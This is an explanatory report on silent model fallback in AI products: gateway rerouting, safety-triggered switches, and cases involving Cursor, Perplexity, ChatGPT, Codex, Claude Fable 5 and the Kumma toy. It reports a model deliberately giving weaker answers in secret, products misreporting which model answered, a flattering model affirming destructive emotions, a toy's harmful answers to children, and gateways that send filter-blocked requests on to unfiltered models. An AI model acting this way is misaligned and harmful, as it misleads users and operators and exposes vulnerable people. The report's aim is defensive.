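# Silent model fallback: what happens to safety when an AI product switches to a smaller model during an outage

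## What model fallback is and why it can affect safety

Model fallback means sending a request to a second AI model when the first cannot or should not answer it. Many companies that offer an AI assistant rent the model behind it from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When the provider's service fails, the assistant fails too unless it can switch to another model. The second model is often smaller, older or cheaper than the first, and its answer usually appears in the same window under the same product name.

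Switching models can affect safety because some of a product's safeguards are in the software around the model and others are in the model itself. A team that tested its product with one model knows how that model and the software behave together. After a switch, the product runs on a combination the team may never have tested, while monitors that count successful responses continue to show success. There is no confirmed public case of an outage fallback leading to harmful output. The concern is based on how the model and the software work together.

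### The path of a message

For example, a customer might tell a pharmacy chain's AI assistant that she took her sleeping tablet an hour ago and is still awake, and ask whether she can take two more. The company's rule in this example is that the assistant gives no dosing advice beyond the printed leaflet and sends such questions to a pharmacist.

Her message goes from the chain's app to a gateway, which is software between an application and model providers that routes, retries and switches requests. An input filter then checks the text. This is a type of content filter, a separate classifier or rule set that examines prompts or answers and can block them. If the message passes, it goes to the model with the system prompt, the standing instructions that include the company's rule about doses. The model answers or declines, and an output filter checks its response before the customer reads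 it.

A trained refusal occurs when the model itself declines, because of a tendency that particular model has learned. The customer may be unable to tell it from a filter's block, and the developer can easily confuse them too. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, explains that both events return the same label, "refusal", and that a separate field shows which classifier was responsible. Both also return status code 200, the web's ordinary signal for success.

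Products can run filters in the application, in the gateway, or at the provider, where they come bundled with the provider's model. If a filter breaks down, a product fails open if it lets requests through unchecked and fails closed if it stops them.

Suppose the primary model, the one the pharmacy intends to use and tested its assistant with, is down. The gateway sends the customer's message and receives an error, or receives nothing before the time limit. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the documentation of one such gateway, says that the gateway repeats the call a set number of times and then moves to the next model on a list the operator wrote. In LiteLLM's code, one function wraps the model call and handles retries, and another wraps that function and handles fallbacks. The application receives a single answer, written by the fallback model, which is the model that answers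 when the primary does not.

The fallback model receives the same system prompt but may interpret it differently. Filters in the pharmacy's own application keep running, but the first provider's filters no longer apply if the fallback model comes from another company. Which requests the customer is refused now depends on the second model's training. Part of the conversation can also be lost. When LiteLLM sends a request to a different provider, it removes the encrypted reasoning that the first model produced on earlier turns, because the second model cannot decrypt it. The second model then has to reason from scratch.

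The backup is sometimes the stronger model. One of LiteLLM's sample configurations falls back from a small model to Claude Opus, a large one. The team may not have tested its safeguards with that model either, but the rest of this section covers fallback from a large model to a small one, which is more worrying.

### Four reasons for a switch

An outage fallback is an automatic switch to another model when the primary model returns errors, times out, is overloaded or is withdrawn. It moves every request that arrives while the problem lasts, whatever the request is about. Bifrost, another gateway, includes a retired model among the failures that trigger its recovery steps, so a fallback can begin the day a provider retires a model and continue indefinitely.

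A usage or capacity limit can cause the same change while the primary model is working normally. When an account has spent its budget or used up its quota, the software switches to another model. LiteLLM has a feature for this called "budget fallbacks". Its general fallback rule covers both error 429 (too many requests) and error 500 (a server fault), so a count of fallbacks alone doesn't distinguish usage or capacity limits from outages.

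In a safety-triggered fallback, a classifier flags a request and the system deliberately sends it to a different model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a working example in which Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may pass requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5. Bricken and colleagues write that the developer receives a refusal if the backup is overloaded, so the system fails closed.

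Gateways offer a fallback with a similar trigger but nearly the opposite purpose. LiteLLM's "content policy fallback" takes a request that one provider rejected on policy grounds and sends it to another model, possibly at another company, to get an answer. The word "policy" in a configuration file is therefore not a reliable sign of protection, and it helps to check where the request goes.

The last reason is that the provider may change the system behind a model name without disclosing it. Operators cannot find this by reading their own code, because the name in their configuration stays the same. The nearest documented case is from June 2026, when Anthropic apologised for a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that users could not see and promised that flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer, 2026). That case was unrelated to an outage, but customers had only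 the model's answers as evidence, as they would after an unannounced change of model.

### Silent to the user, silent to the operator

A switch to a fallback model can be silent to the user, the operator, or both. It is silent to the user when the product does not show it, and silent to the operator when it does not appear in the records where the operator would look.

When Anthropic's consumer apps switch models for safety reasons, they show the user a notice and label the answer with the serving model, the one that produced it. Outage fallbacks through a gateway tend to be hidden from the user but recorded for the operator. Each row in LiteLLM's spending log lists the model the application requested, the model that served the request, and the number of fallbacks attempted. According to LiteLLM, a successful response also carries that number in a header. The pharmacy's customer sees none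 of this unless a developer decides to display it.

Bricken and colleagues explain that a classifier may block a streaming request to Claude Fable 5 before any text has gone out. The stream then begins with the fallback model's reply, and no event marks the change. Later turns of that conversation can go straight to the fallback model, also without a marker. The usage record at the end of each turn shows which model served it, but a team that logs only the model it requested will have wrong statistics for every such turn.

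A product can also leave the change of model to the user instead of switching automatically, with the drawback that the user sees a failure. *Zi cu probleme pentru inteligența artificială* (Ion, 2026) reported that during an outage in September 2026, people who used Grok through X saw an error message that the model was overloaded and that they could try again or "pick a different model".

### Two senses of "safer"

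A smaller model is often safer in the sense that it is less capable of causing harm. If it cannot write a working exploit, no phrasing of the request will produce one. Anthropic's safety-triggered fallback depends on this. The company matches safeguards to each model's capability, and biology questions to Opus 5 do not fall back at all because it is weaker than Fable 5 at long biology research tasks. Some test results show the loss of capability. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 percent of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The two models answered different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference between them.

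In the other sense of "safer", a safer model more reliably refuses requests it should refuse and follows the product's rules. Knowing less about dangerous subjects does not guarantee either. A smaller model may refuse less reliably, or lose track of an instruction that the primary model followed. Finding out whether a particular fallback model has these problems requires testing it in the product, because size alone does not determine the answer.

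Switching to a smaller model may make disallowed answers less harmful on average but more frequent. The harmful-response rate is the share of disallowed requests that receive a disallowed answer from the whole product, including its filters. The expected harm from a disallowed request is this rate multiplied by the average harm of a disallowed answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate is 1 in 100 with the primary model and 4 in 100 with the fallback. If the fallback's disallowed answers are half as harmful on average, expected harm doubles. The switch reduces expected harm only if they are less than a quarter as harmful.

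How far *s* falls depends on the subject. For a request about growing a dangerous pathogen, it may fall a long way, because the danger comes from the expertise in the answer. For the customer with the sleeping tablets, it hardly falls at all, because telling her to take two more requires no expertise. A small model can do that as easily as a large one, so the risk depends almost entirely on *r*. Many ordinary products have rules much more like the pharmacy's than like a biosecurity policy.

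This is also why Anthropic's practice is weak evidence that outage fallbacks are safe. Anthropic picks out requests on subjects where lower capability is itself a protection, and sends them to a model that it chose for this purpose and that has its own safety systems. It doesn't reroute every flagged request; it blocks outright any attempt to extract a model's internal reasoning. An outage fallback sends every request to a model that someone may have chosen for its price or uptime.

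### Why so many products have a fallback

Providers fail often enough that a product without a backup will sometimes be unavailable. The most cited figures come from Ookla, an internet measurement company that analysed 471 days of American data from Downdetector, a site where users report faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that major disruption days for leading AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* defines a major disruption day as one when a service draws more than ten times its median daily number of reports.

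The total of 51 counts each service's days separately, so one calendar date can count more than once. Claude had 39 of those days, Gemini 7, Microsoft Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* notes that the data record complaints from users in the United States, not uptime. It also says that Ookla took each median over the whole period and that Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025. That probably inflates the rise, because a service that gains many users will more easily exceed a threshold based partly on its quiet months. The count rose even without Claude, since the other three services had 12 such days in early 2026, while all four together had 6 a year earlier.

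The outages of 3 September 2026 showed why a product might need a backup model, and why that backup might also fail. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed that morning, Pacific time, which Walker (2026) described in *Widespread AI outage underway* as an unusual coincidence. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the first reports between 6.23 and 7.45 am and the fixes between 9.15 and 10.05 am. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceX, which runs Grok's computing centre in Memphis, reported an outage there and apologised to "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, so a link is plausible, but eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reported that no common cause had been established. A product with ChatGPT as its primary model and Claude Opus as its backup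 could have lost both.

Claude's smaller models seem to have fared better. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, includes what Anthropic described as an exhaustive list of affected models: Mythos and Fable 5.1, Mythos and Fable 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6. These are all large models, and the list doesn't include the smaller Sonnet and Haiku lines. Ganti's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now* (2026), written during the outage, says Haiku seemed unaffected so far. The evidence for Sonnet is thinner. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), from the anonymous blog The AI Downside, says Sonnet answered while Opus returned errors, but IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) lists a separate Sonnet fault of about 22 minutes on the same date. A product that fell back from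 Opus to Haiku could therefore probably have kept answering all morning, but it is not publicly known whether any product did this or how its answers changed.

The notices also show that an outage can affect the models used for safety-triggered fallback. At 15:25 UTC Anthropic reported that only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing. Anthropic sends blocked Fable requests to these two models, biology requests to Opus 5 and hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Fable had recovered, but its backups kept failing for roughly forty more minutes, until Anthropic deployed its fix. Under the rule that Bricken and colleagues describe for Anthropic's API, a flagged request would have stayed refused whenever its backup was unavailable.

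A smaller model from the same provider may fail at the same time as the larger one. Switching to a smaller model suited the fault on 21 July 2026, since Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) lists only one large model. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5* (2026) covers a fault the next day that affected both a large and a small model, although Haiku recovered about an hour before the incident closed. On 25 July, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5906* (2026), Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and other models all had errors for about half an hour. In May, only the small models had errors, as the title of Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5* (2026) indicates.

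A fault can affect several of a provider's models at once, which is the practical reason to keep a backup at a different company. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro after the September outages that businesses should adopt "multi-model strategies" and fallback workflows. That advice is sensible for availability, but following it would also mean that the pharmacy had a second model, trained to refuse different requests and running without the first provider's filters.

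## What has happened in consumer products

AI companies have acknowledged switching models during outages, showing the wrong model's name beside an answer, and weakening a model's answers without telling users. There is much less evidence about how any of this affected safety. No company in the cases below confirmed that an outage fallback had produced harmful output. The best-documented harmful answers came from a talking teddy bear, which was running on its default model at the time.

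OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own safety-triggered fallbacks in some detail. The evidence for the outage fallbacks at Cursor and Perplexity is weaker, consisting of a forum reply and a chief executive's explanation relayed by another company's blog. None of these accounts compares how often the original and fallback models refused disallowed requests. No harmful case has been confirmed, but that is weak reassurance because someone who gets a bad answer from a fallback model has no reason to suspect a switch unless the product shows it.

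| Product and date | Trigger | Intended model, then replacement | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, undated | Provider outage | Probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then other companies' models | Unclear |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | Fault in the automatic switcher | GPT-5's reasoning model, then probably its faster model | Nothing at the time |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Sensitive or emotional message | The user's chosen model, then a stricter one | Nothing, unless they asked |
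| Perplexity, November 2025 | Peak demand, model error or fraud prevention | Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reportedly Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2 Flash | The wrong model's name |
| Kumma teddy bear, November 2025 | OpenAI's suspension of the developer | GPT-4o, then GPT-5.1 as an option | A choice of models in a web portal |
| Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity classifier, sometimes in error | GPT-5.3-Codex, then GPT-5.2 | At first, a notice in one test version only |
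| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cybersecurity or biology classifier | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 | A notice and the serving model's name |
| Claude Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Government order | Fable 5, then whatever backup each product had | Whatever each product chose to show |

### Outage fallbacks that users did not see

The clearest example of an outage fallback comes from Cursor, a code editor whose users choose among AI models from several companies. In *Model fallback?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a staff member explained a drop in quality by saying that a model provider was down and Cursor could only reroute queries to other models in the meantime. They added that such downtime was very rare and "usually goes unnoticed by most of our users", and that only people used to a certain model's performance were likely to notice the difference. The staff member meant this as reassurance,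 but it also means most users did not know that a different model, with different trained refusals, was answering them.

One user asked the Cursor editor to display a message whenever it sent a prompt meant for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to another model, such as GPT-4o. A reply suggests that Cursor may already have had such a message, though this user had evidently not seen it. GPT-4o was only the user's example, so the thread is weak evidence of which models took over. The discussion was about quality and doesn't show whether the editor's refusals changed.

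Perplexity, an AI search service, lets paying subscribers choose the model that writes their answers. From early November 2025, subscribers reported that they had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 but received answers from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 or from Gemini 2 Flash, while the page still displayed Sonnet's name. According to remio's *The Perplexity Scam*, they discovered this by inspecting the traffic between their browsers and Perplexity's servers. One of them wrote a browser extension that raised an alert when the model named in the traffic differed from the one selected.

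According to remio's *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, confirmed that the company sometimes uses a fallback model when demand for the chosen model peaks, when that model returns an error, or to prevent fraud after prolonged heavy use. He said a bug caused the small icon under each answer to show the wrong model in these cases. He also said the team had fixed the icon and would experiment with banners to make model use more transparent, but he did not promise to stop the fallbacks.

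On this account, Perplexity had an outage fallback, a capacity fallback and a restriction on heavy users, and all three looked the same to subscribers. Many subscribers suspected that Perplexity also switched models to save money, since Haiku costs about a third as much as Sonnet, and they noted that the supposed bugs always seemed to favour the company. That pattern also fits Srinivas's explanation, because a model with spare capacity at peak times is likely to be a small, cheap one. remio sells its own AI assistant and relies heavily on subscribers' posts, so its reports are better evidence that the mismatch existed than of anyone's motive.

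It is unclear how many answers came from a fallback model or for how long, although one subscriber described a decline over several months. There is also no comparison of what Sonnet and its replacements would refuse inside Perplexity's product. Subscribers asked Perplexity to stop switching models without their consent, to warn them clearly when a switch was necessary, and to add a setting to turn fallback off, even if that meant waiting or seeing an error.

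Users can also suspect a switch that never happened. In a later Cursor thread, *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a user accused the company of quietly downgrading models and invited others to post test results. Cursor denied it, saying it forwards each request to the model the user selected. One participant had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 what model it was, through a direct connection to Anthropic's API, and got the answer Sonnet 3.5. The name a model gives for itself is therefore poor evidence of a switch. Cursor's denial is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement about rerouting during outages, unless its practice had changed or the denial covered only normal operation.

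A drop in quality is also poor evidence that a product has switched models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes several weeks of worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic found it difficult to distinguish the first complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and it said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users noticed a real change, but they could not have worked out its cause from the answers alone.

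### Faults in the switching itself

Some products choose a model for each message as part of normal operation. If the component that makes the choice breaks, the effect can resemble an outage fallback even though every model is working.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, an automatic switcher was supposed to send easier messages to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the switcher had not worked for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. His explanation implies that the fast model answered messages meant for the reasoning model.

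The launch also removed older models that people were attached to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who lost GPT-4o or o3 without warning. One wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman soon said that OpenAI would bring back GPT-4o, allow paid users about 3,000 reasoning requests a week, and show which model was in use.

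Users complained about ChatGPT's ability and manner, and there is no public evidence on whether it refused different requests while the switcher was broken. The Reddit post suggests that someone who relies on a model during a mental health crisis may be worse off when its manner suddenly changes. A count of disallowed answers would miss this risk, because the new model may not break any rule.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the fault was in the classifier that decided when to switch models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level at which its own rules require extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) warned that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and might affect developers doing security work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system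 sends high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has less cybersecurity ability. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

A week after the announcement, a paying subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt very different. The subscriber turned on logging and posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News. It was dated 12 February and recorded a completed response from a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. Codex had shown no message about the change. OpenAI had begun switching models before most users could see that it was doing so, because it had added a notice only to the latest alpha (early test) version of its command-line tool. It promised to add one to all its other clients within days.

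Some of the flags were also wrong. In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug at OpenAI had marked innocent users as potential abusers and that the company appeared to have fixed it. This one user's account does not establish how many people the bug affected. In its documentation, OpenAI admits more generally that the monitors may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It asked users to report mistakes and let them regain the newer model by verifying their identity. Verification may not always have been enough, since a user later commented in *Ask HN* that the problem had returned on a verified account.

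OpenAI applied some of these checks to whole accounts, and said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that after repeated flags, the system could reroute every request from an account until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. A safety-triggered fallback then affects as many kinds of request as an outage fallback does, sending a developer's spreadsheet script to the backup model along with any attempt to write an exploit. The known effects on Codex users were slower work and answers they found worse, and the reports do not include harmful output.

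Developers who called the model through OpenAI's API may have been treated differently. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes what appears to be OpenAI's policy, under which the API would return an error labelled "cyber_policy" if suspicious activity passed a threshold. A company building on the API would then have had to decide how to handle the error, whereas a Codex subscriber received an answer from a substitute model.

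Vaughan reports that by April 2026 the command-line tool and the app displayed a notice when they rerouted a request, although users had by then documented dozens of false positives. OpenAI later retired both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers. By early June, a user called KenkoGeek (2026) was asking for GPT-5.3-Codex back on OpenAI's developer forum.

### Switches meant to protect people

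In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that moves sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a stricter model. The company had first described the idea as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but The Decoder reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said it applied to "sensitive or emotional topics" in general. The test came after OpenAI withdrew a spring update to GPT-4o that had made the model more flattering and led it to affirm destructive emotions, including suicidal ones.

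The router chooses a model for each message, so a person using GPT-4o might receive one reply from GPT-5, or from a variant that users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety", and the next from GPT-4o again. ChatGPT did not announce the change, but Turley said it would name the model if asked. Asking may be more reliable than the Haiku test in the Cursor thread, because OpenAI can include the serving model's name in ChatGPT's instructions. It still depends on the user suspecting a switch.

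A technical review cited by The Decoder found that the router also redirected harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona. Users also seem to have found that prompts that might be asking for something illegal went to a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini". If "mini" means a smaller model, OpenAI was deliberately sending some of its riskier requests to one. Critics found the system patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. The stricter model may well have handled distress better than GPT-4o, but The Decoder reports no measurements of this.

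Anthropic made model switching more visible in Claude Fable 5. At the model's release on 9 June 2026, classifiers sent flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a document that someone else wrote can trigger a switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, which is much the same control that Perplexity's subscribers had asked for. A flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

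Fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions involved a fallback, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Many of those switches were unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so people asking about their symptoms or laboratory results could get an answer from the weaker model. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. By then the backup for biology was Opus 5.

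A dispute over Fable's safeguards produced some evidence on how much protection a weaker model provides. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration, so sending that request to a smaller model would not have made the answer less dangerous.

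Anthropic argued from this that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. That conclusion served Anthropic's interests, since the government had restricted its model at the time.

Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a safeguard that users could not see, and later apologised for it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, described the safeguard as "not visible to the user". According to mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, Fable itself gave a deliberately weaker answer instead of falling back to another model. A log of which model served each request would therefore have looked normal.

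*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on why it had hidden the safeguard. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be aimed more narrowly, with few false positives, and released sooner. Anthropic concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and began replacing the hidden safeguard that week.

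The argument for secrecy has some force for outages too, because attackers could use a notice that a weaker model is answering to time their attempts. But attackers can often recognise a model from its answers, as the Codex subscriber learned to do, while secrecy leaves ordinary users uninformed.

### A primary model withdrawn overnight

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order, which came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' findings, required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic says it suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,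 and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

This outage lasted nearly three weeks, whereas most last minutes or hours, and for most of that time operators could not have known when it would end. Any product that used Fable 5 as its primary model had to switch to a backup or stop working. Anthropic does not say how many products switched, or which models they switched to.

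The most detailed account of what such a switch can break is *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, by the developer Kondratiuk. The suspension prompted him to spend the following Saturday checking whether his backup plan worked. He ran his most important workflow, which turns a software specification into a list of engineering tasks, once from start to finish on another company's model, a test he had been putting off. His article does not indicate that the workflow had been running on Fable 5.

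The prompt failed first. He had gradually shortened it to suit his usual model, which filled in the missing structure. The backup model gave vague, disorganised output from the same prompt. He spent about twenty minutes rewriting it to specify the answer's format and rules such as the maximum size of a task.

The second failure was harder to notice. One step fetched live data through a tool call, in which the model asks the surrounding software to run a function. The backup model formatted its tool calls differently, so the call did nothing, and the model wrote a plausible answer from out-of-date information. When a reader asked whether there had been any sign of the problem, Kondratiuk replied that the status was green and there was no error to search for. He had caught the problem only because he was looking for one. He added that a rehearsal on a less important workflow had turned up two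 silent failures in its first ten minutes.

This report comes from one developer, who does not name the models, and the stale data did no harm. It is still useful evidence because many products perform safety functions through tool calls. The pharmacy's assistant, for example, might use a tool call to pass a dosing question to a pharmacist. If the fallback model's call did nothing, the assistant could tell the customer that a pharmacist would be in touch even though none had received her question. The software would record a successful response, and a filter for dosing advice would not flag the answer.

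Switching back to the primary model carried a similar but smaller risk. During the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A team that went back to Fable 5 in July was using the same model name with a different filter, so its June test results no longer fully applied.

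### Kumma, a replacement after harmful answers

Kumma is a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, a company in Singapore. Its case is a model replacement, not an outage fallback, but the harmful output is clearly reported and the provider cut off the primary model. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, reported the results of its tests on AI toys on 13 November 2025. Malay Mail (2025), in a story from the news agency AFP, quotes the group's finding that Kumma, which first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was "particularly sexually explicit". The bear also told testers where to find knives. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* reports that it explained how to light matches.

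OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the developer of the Kumma teddy bear, for violating its policies, which it told reporters forbid any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* notes that some conversations with Kumma lasted up to an hour, and that safeguards can fail over that length of time. FoloToy stopped selling the bear. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that sales resumed about a week later, after what FoloToy called a full week of review, testing and reinforcement of its safety modules.

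Futurism then found GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Instant among the options on the web portal where customers choose the model that powers their bear. It concluded that OpenAI's suspension appeared to be over. In *Bear Market*, also published by Futurism, Landymore was more cautious, writing that it was unclear which model would be the new default or whether OpenAI had restored access. Neither company had replied to questions.

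None of these reports establishes which model the toys used between the suspension and the return to sale. FoloToy could stop selling bears, but families already had some at home. When OpenAI cut off access, those bears might have stopped talking or switched to another company's model. A switch would have been a fallback in a children's product while FoloToy was still reviewing its safeguards.

Searching incident databases is an unreliable way to find harmful fallbacks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1277* groups Kumma with products from Miko and Character.AI, describes the harmful outputs as alleged, and lists several of the toys as reportedly using OpenAI models. An entry like this would not show whether a primary or a fallback model wrote a particular answer.

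Kumma's reported answers show that replacing a model calls for a new safety test, even when the replacement is newer and probably better. They are not evidence that smaller backups are dangerous, because they came from GPT-4o, a large model that was the toy's default. RJ Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, told Landymore that a week seemed "on the short side" for FoloToy's review and that the real question was whether the toys performed better than before. Customers can choose between several models in the portal, so FoloToy would need to answer that question for each one.

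## Finding every path by which the model can change

To test every model that might answer its users, a team needs to know which models those are. FoloToy could read the list from its own web portal. In other products, several pieces of software written by different people at different times may be able to switch the model, and there may be no complete list.

The surest way to find the switches is to follow one message from the user's screen to the model and back. This means listing, for each piece of software that handles the message, every condition that would send it to a different model, and which model that is. Reading the code is a good start but will miss some switches, because software can keep them in a database, attach them to an account, or turn them on by default.

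### Gateway settings

The gateway is usually the best place to start. The LiteLLM gateway, for example, has four lists of backup models. The context-length list applies when a conversation is too long for the model, and the content-policy list applies when a provider rejects a request under its content rules. The general list covers failures such as timeouts, rate limits and server faults. The default list applies to any model without its own entry.

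LiteLLM's documentation is inconsistent about which errors the general list covers. On the fallbacks page, the list covers "all remaining errors" after the two special kinds, whereas in *config_settings* it covers "all errors". The difference matters for a blocked prompt, and the only way to resolve it is to read the gateway's code.

These lists may not be in the configuration file. LiteLLM's *Fallback Management Endpoints* explains that an administrator can change a list with a web request, and that the gateway saves the change to a database and applies it at once. The query that reads a model's fallbacks returns only the general list unless the caller asks for another type, so checking one model takes three queries. Developers can also set fallbacks on a single request, or turn them off for one request or one access key. LiteLLM now skips any backup that the caller's key isn't allowed to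 use, so two customers can have different backups. Earlier releases did not do this, so an upgrade can change which backups a customer gets.

A product can have a fallback that nobody configured. Cortecs, another gateway, turns fallback on by default and chooses the backup itself, usually an older or smaller model from the same family. In an example from Cortecs' *Model Fallback*, the backup for gpt-oss-120b is gpt-oss-20b, which has about a sixth as many parameters, judging by the names. Cortecs also switches when a request contains an unsupported parameter, or when no host of the model meets the project's rules, such as a requirement to stay in the EU. Neither problem goes away by itself, so one mistyped parameter could send every request to the smaller model for months, with status 200 each time and no mention of the original error. The operator would have to read a response header to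 learn which model had answered.

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models and lets them list several in order of preference. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can trigger a switch by default, including downtime, rate limits, over-long conversations and moderation flags. Its sample code lists the latest Claude Sonnet first and then MythoMax, which has 13 billion parameters, judging by its name. The response includes the name of the model that answered.

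Cloudflare's gateway switches to a fallback when a request returns an error or exceeds the operator's time limit. Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* describes a response header that gives the number of the step that succeeded, with 0 for the primary model. Each step is a complete request with its own messages, and in Cloudflare's example the first step includes a system prompt but the second does not. If the pharmacy copied this pattern, its fallback model would never receive the rule about doses.

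### The same model elsewhere, or a different model

Some switches change only the computer that runs the model. LiteLLM's *Router Architecture (Fallbacks / Retries)* describes a model group as a set of deployments with the same name, each of which is one model at one host. The gateway retries a request within the same group, while a fallback sends it to another group.

If every deployment in the group runs the same model, a retry leaves the trained refusals unchanged, but the hosts can still differ in other ways, including their filters. For example, Anthropic offers an automatic switch to another model when its classifiers decline a request. *Fallbacks*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to its testing software, notes that this switch works only through Anthropic's own API, and that the software ignores the setting for Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The same declined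 request could get an answer from Opus 4.8 through one host and a refusal through another.

LiteLLM does not, however, require the models in a group to match. One of its sample configurations has a group called "chat" with GPT-6 Luna first and GPT-6.1 Sol as the backup. Another group, called "mixed", contains three different models, any of which may answer a text message. If the user attaches an image, the gateway rules out the models that accept only text, so adding a photograph can change which model answers. The requested and serving groups in LiteLLM's spending log would still match after such a change. *Load Balancing & Fallback Models*, a guide from the IT services company Infosys, advises against putting different model versions under one name.

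The inventory should therefore record the actual model and host behind each label. It should also include names whose underlying model can change without any failure, such as the "latest" in OpenRouter's sample.

### When a content block counts as an error

The most serious thing to look for is a gateway that treats a content block as a failed request. Suppose a customer's message to the pharmacy suggests that she may harm herself, and the provider's filter blocks it. The filter has worked, but the gateway receives an error and is configured to retry errors on another model. It sends the blocked message to the fallback model, which may have no such filter and may answer.

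Forwarding blocked messages to a backup model can do more harm than an outage fallback. An outage sends the backup model an ordinary mix of messages, nearly all of them harmless, but forwarding sends it only the messages that a filter blocked, every day, even when nothing has failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pharmacy receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 are disallowed, and that the filter blocks 15 of those. In a week, a one-hour outage would send the backup model about one disallowed message, while forwarding would send it 105.

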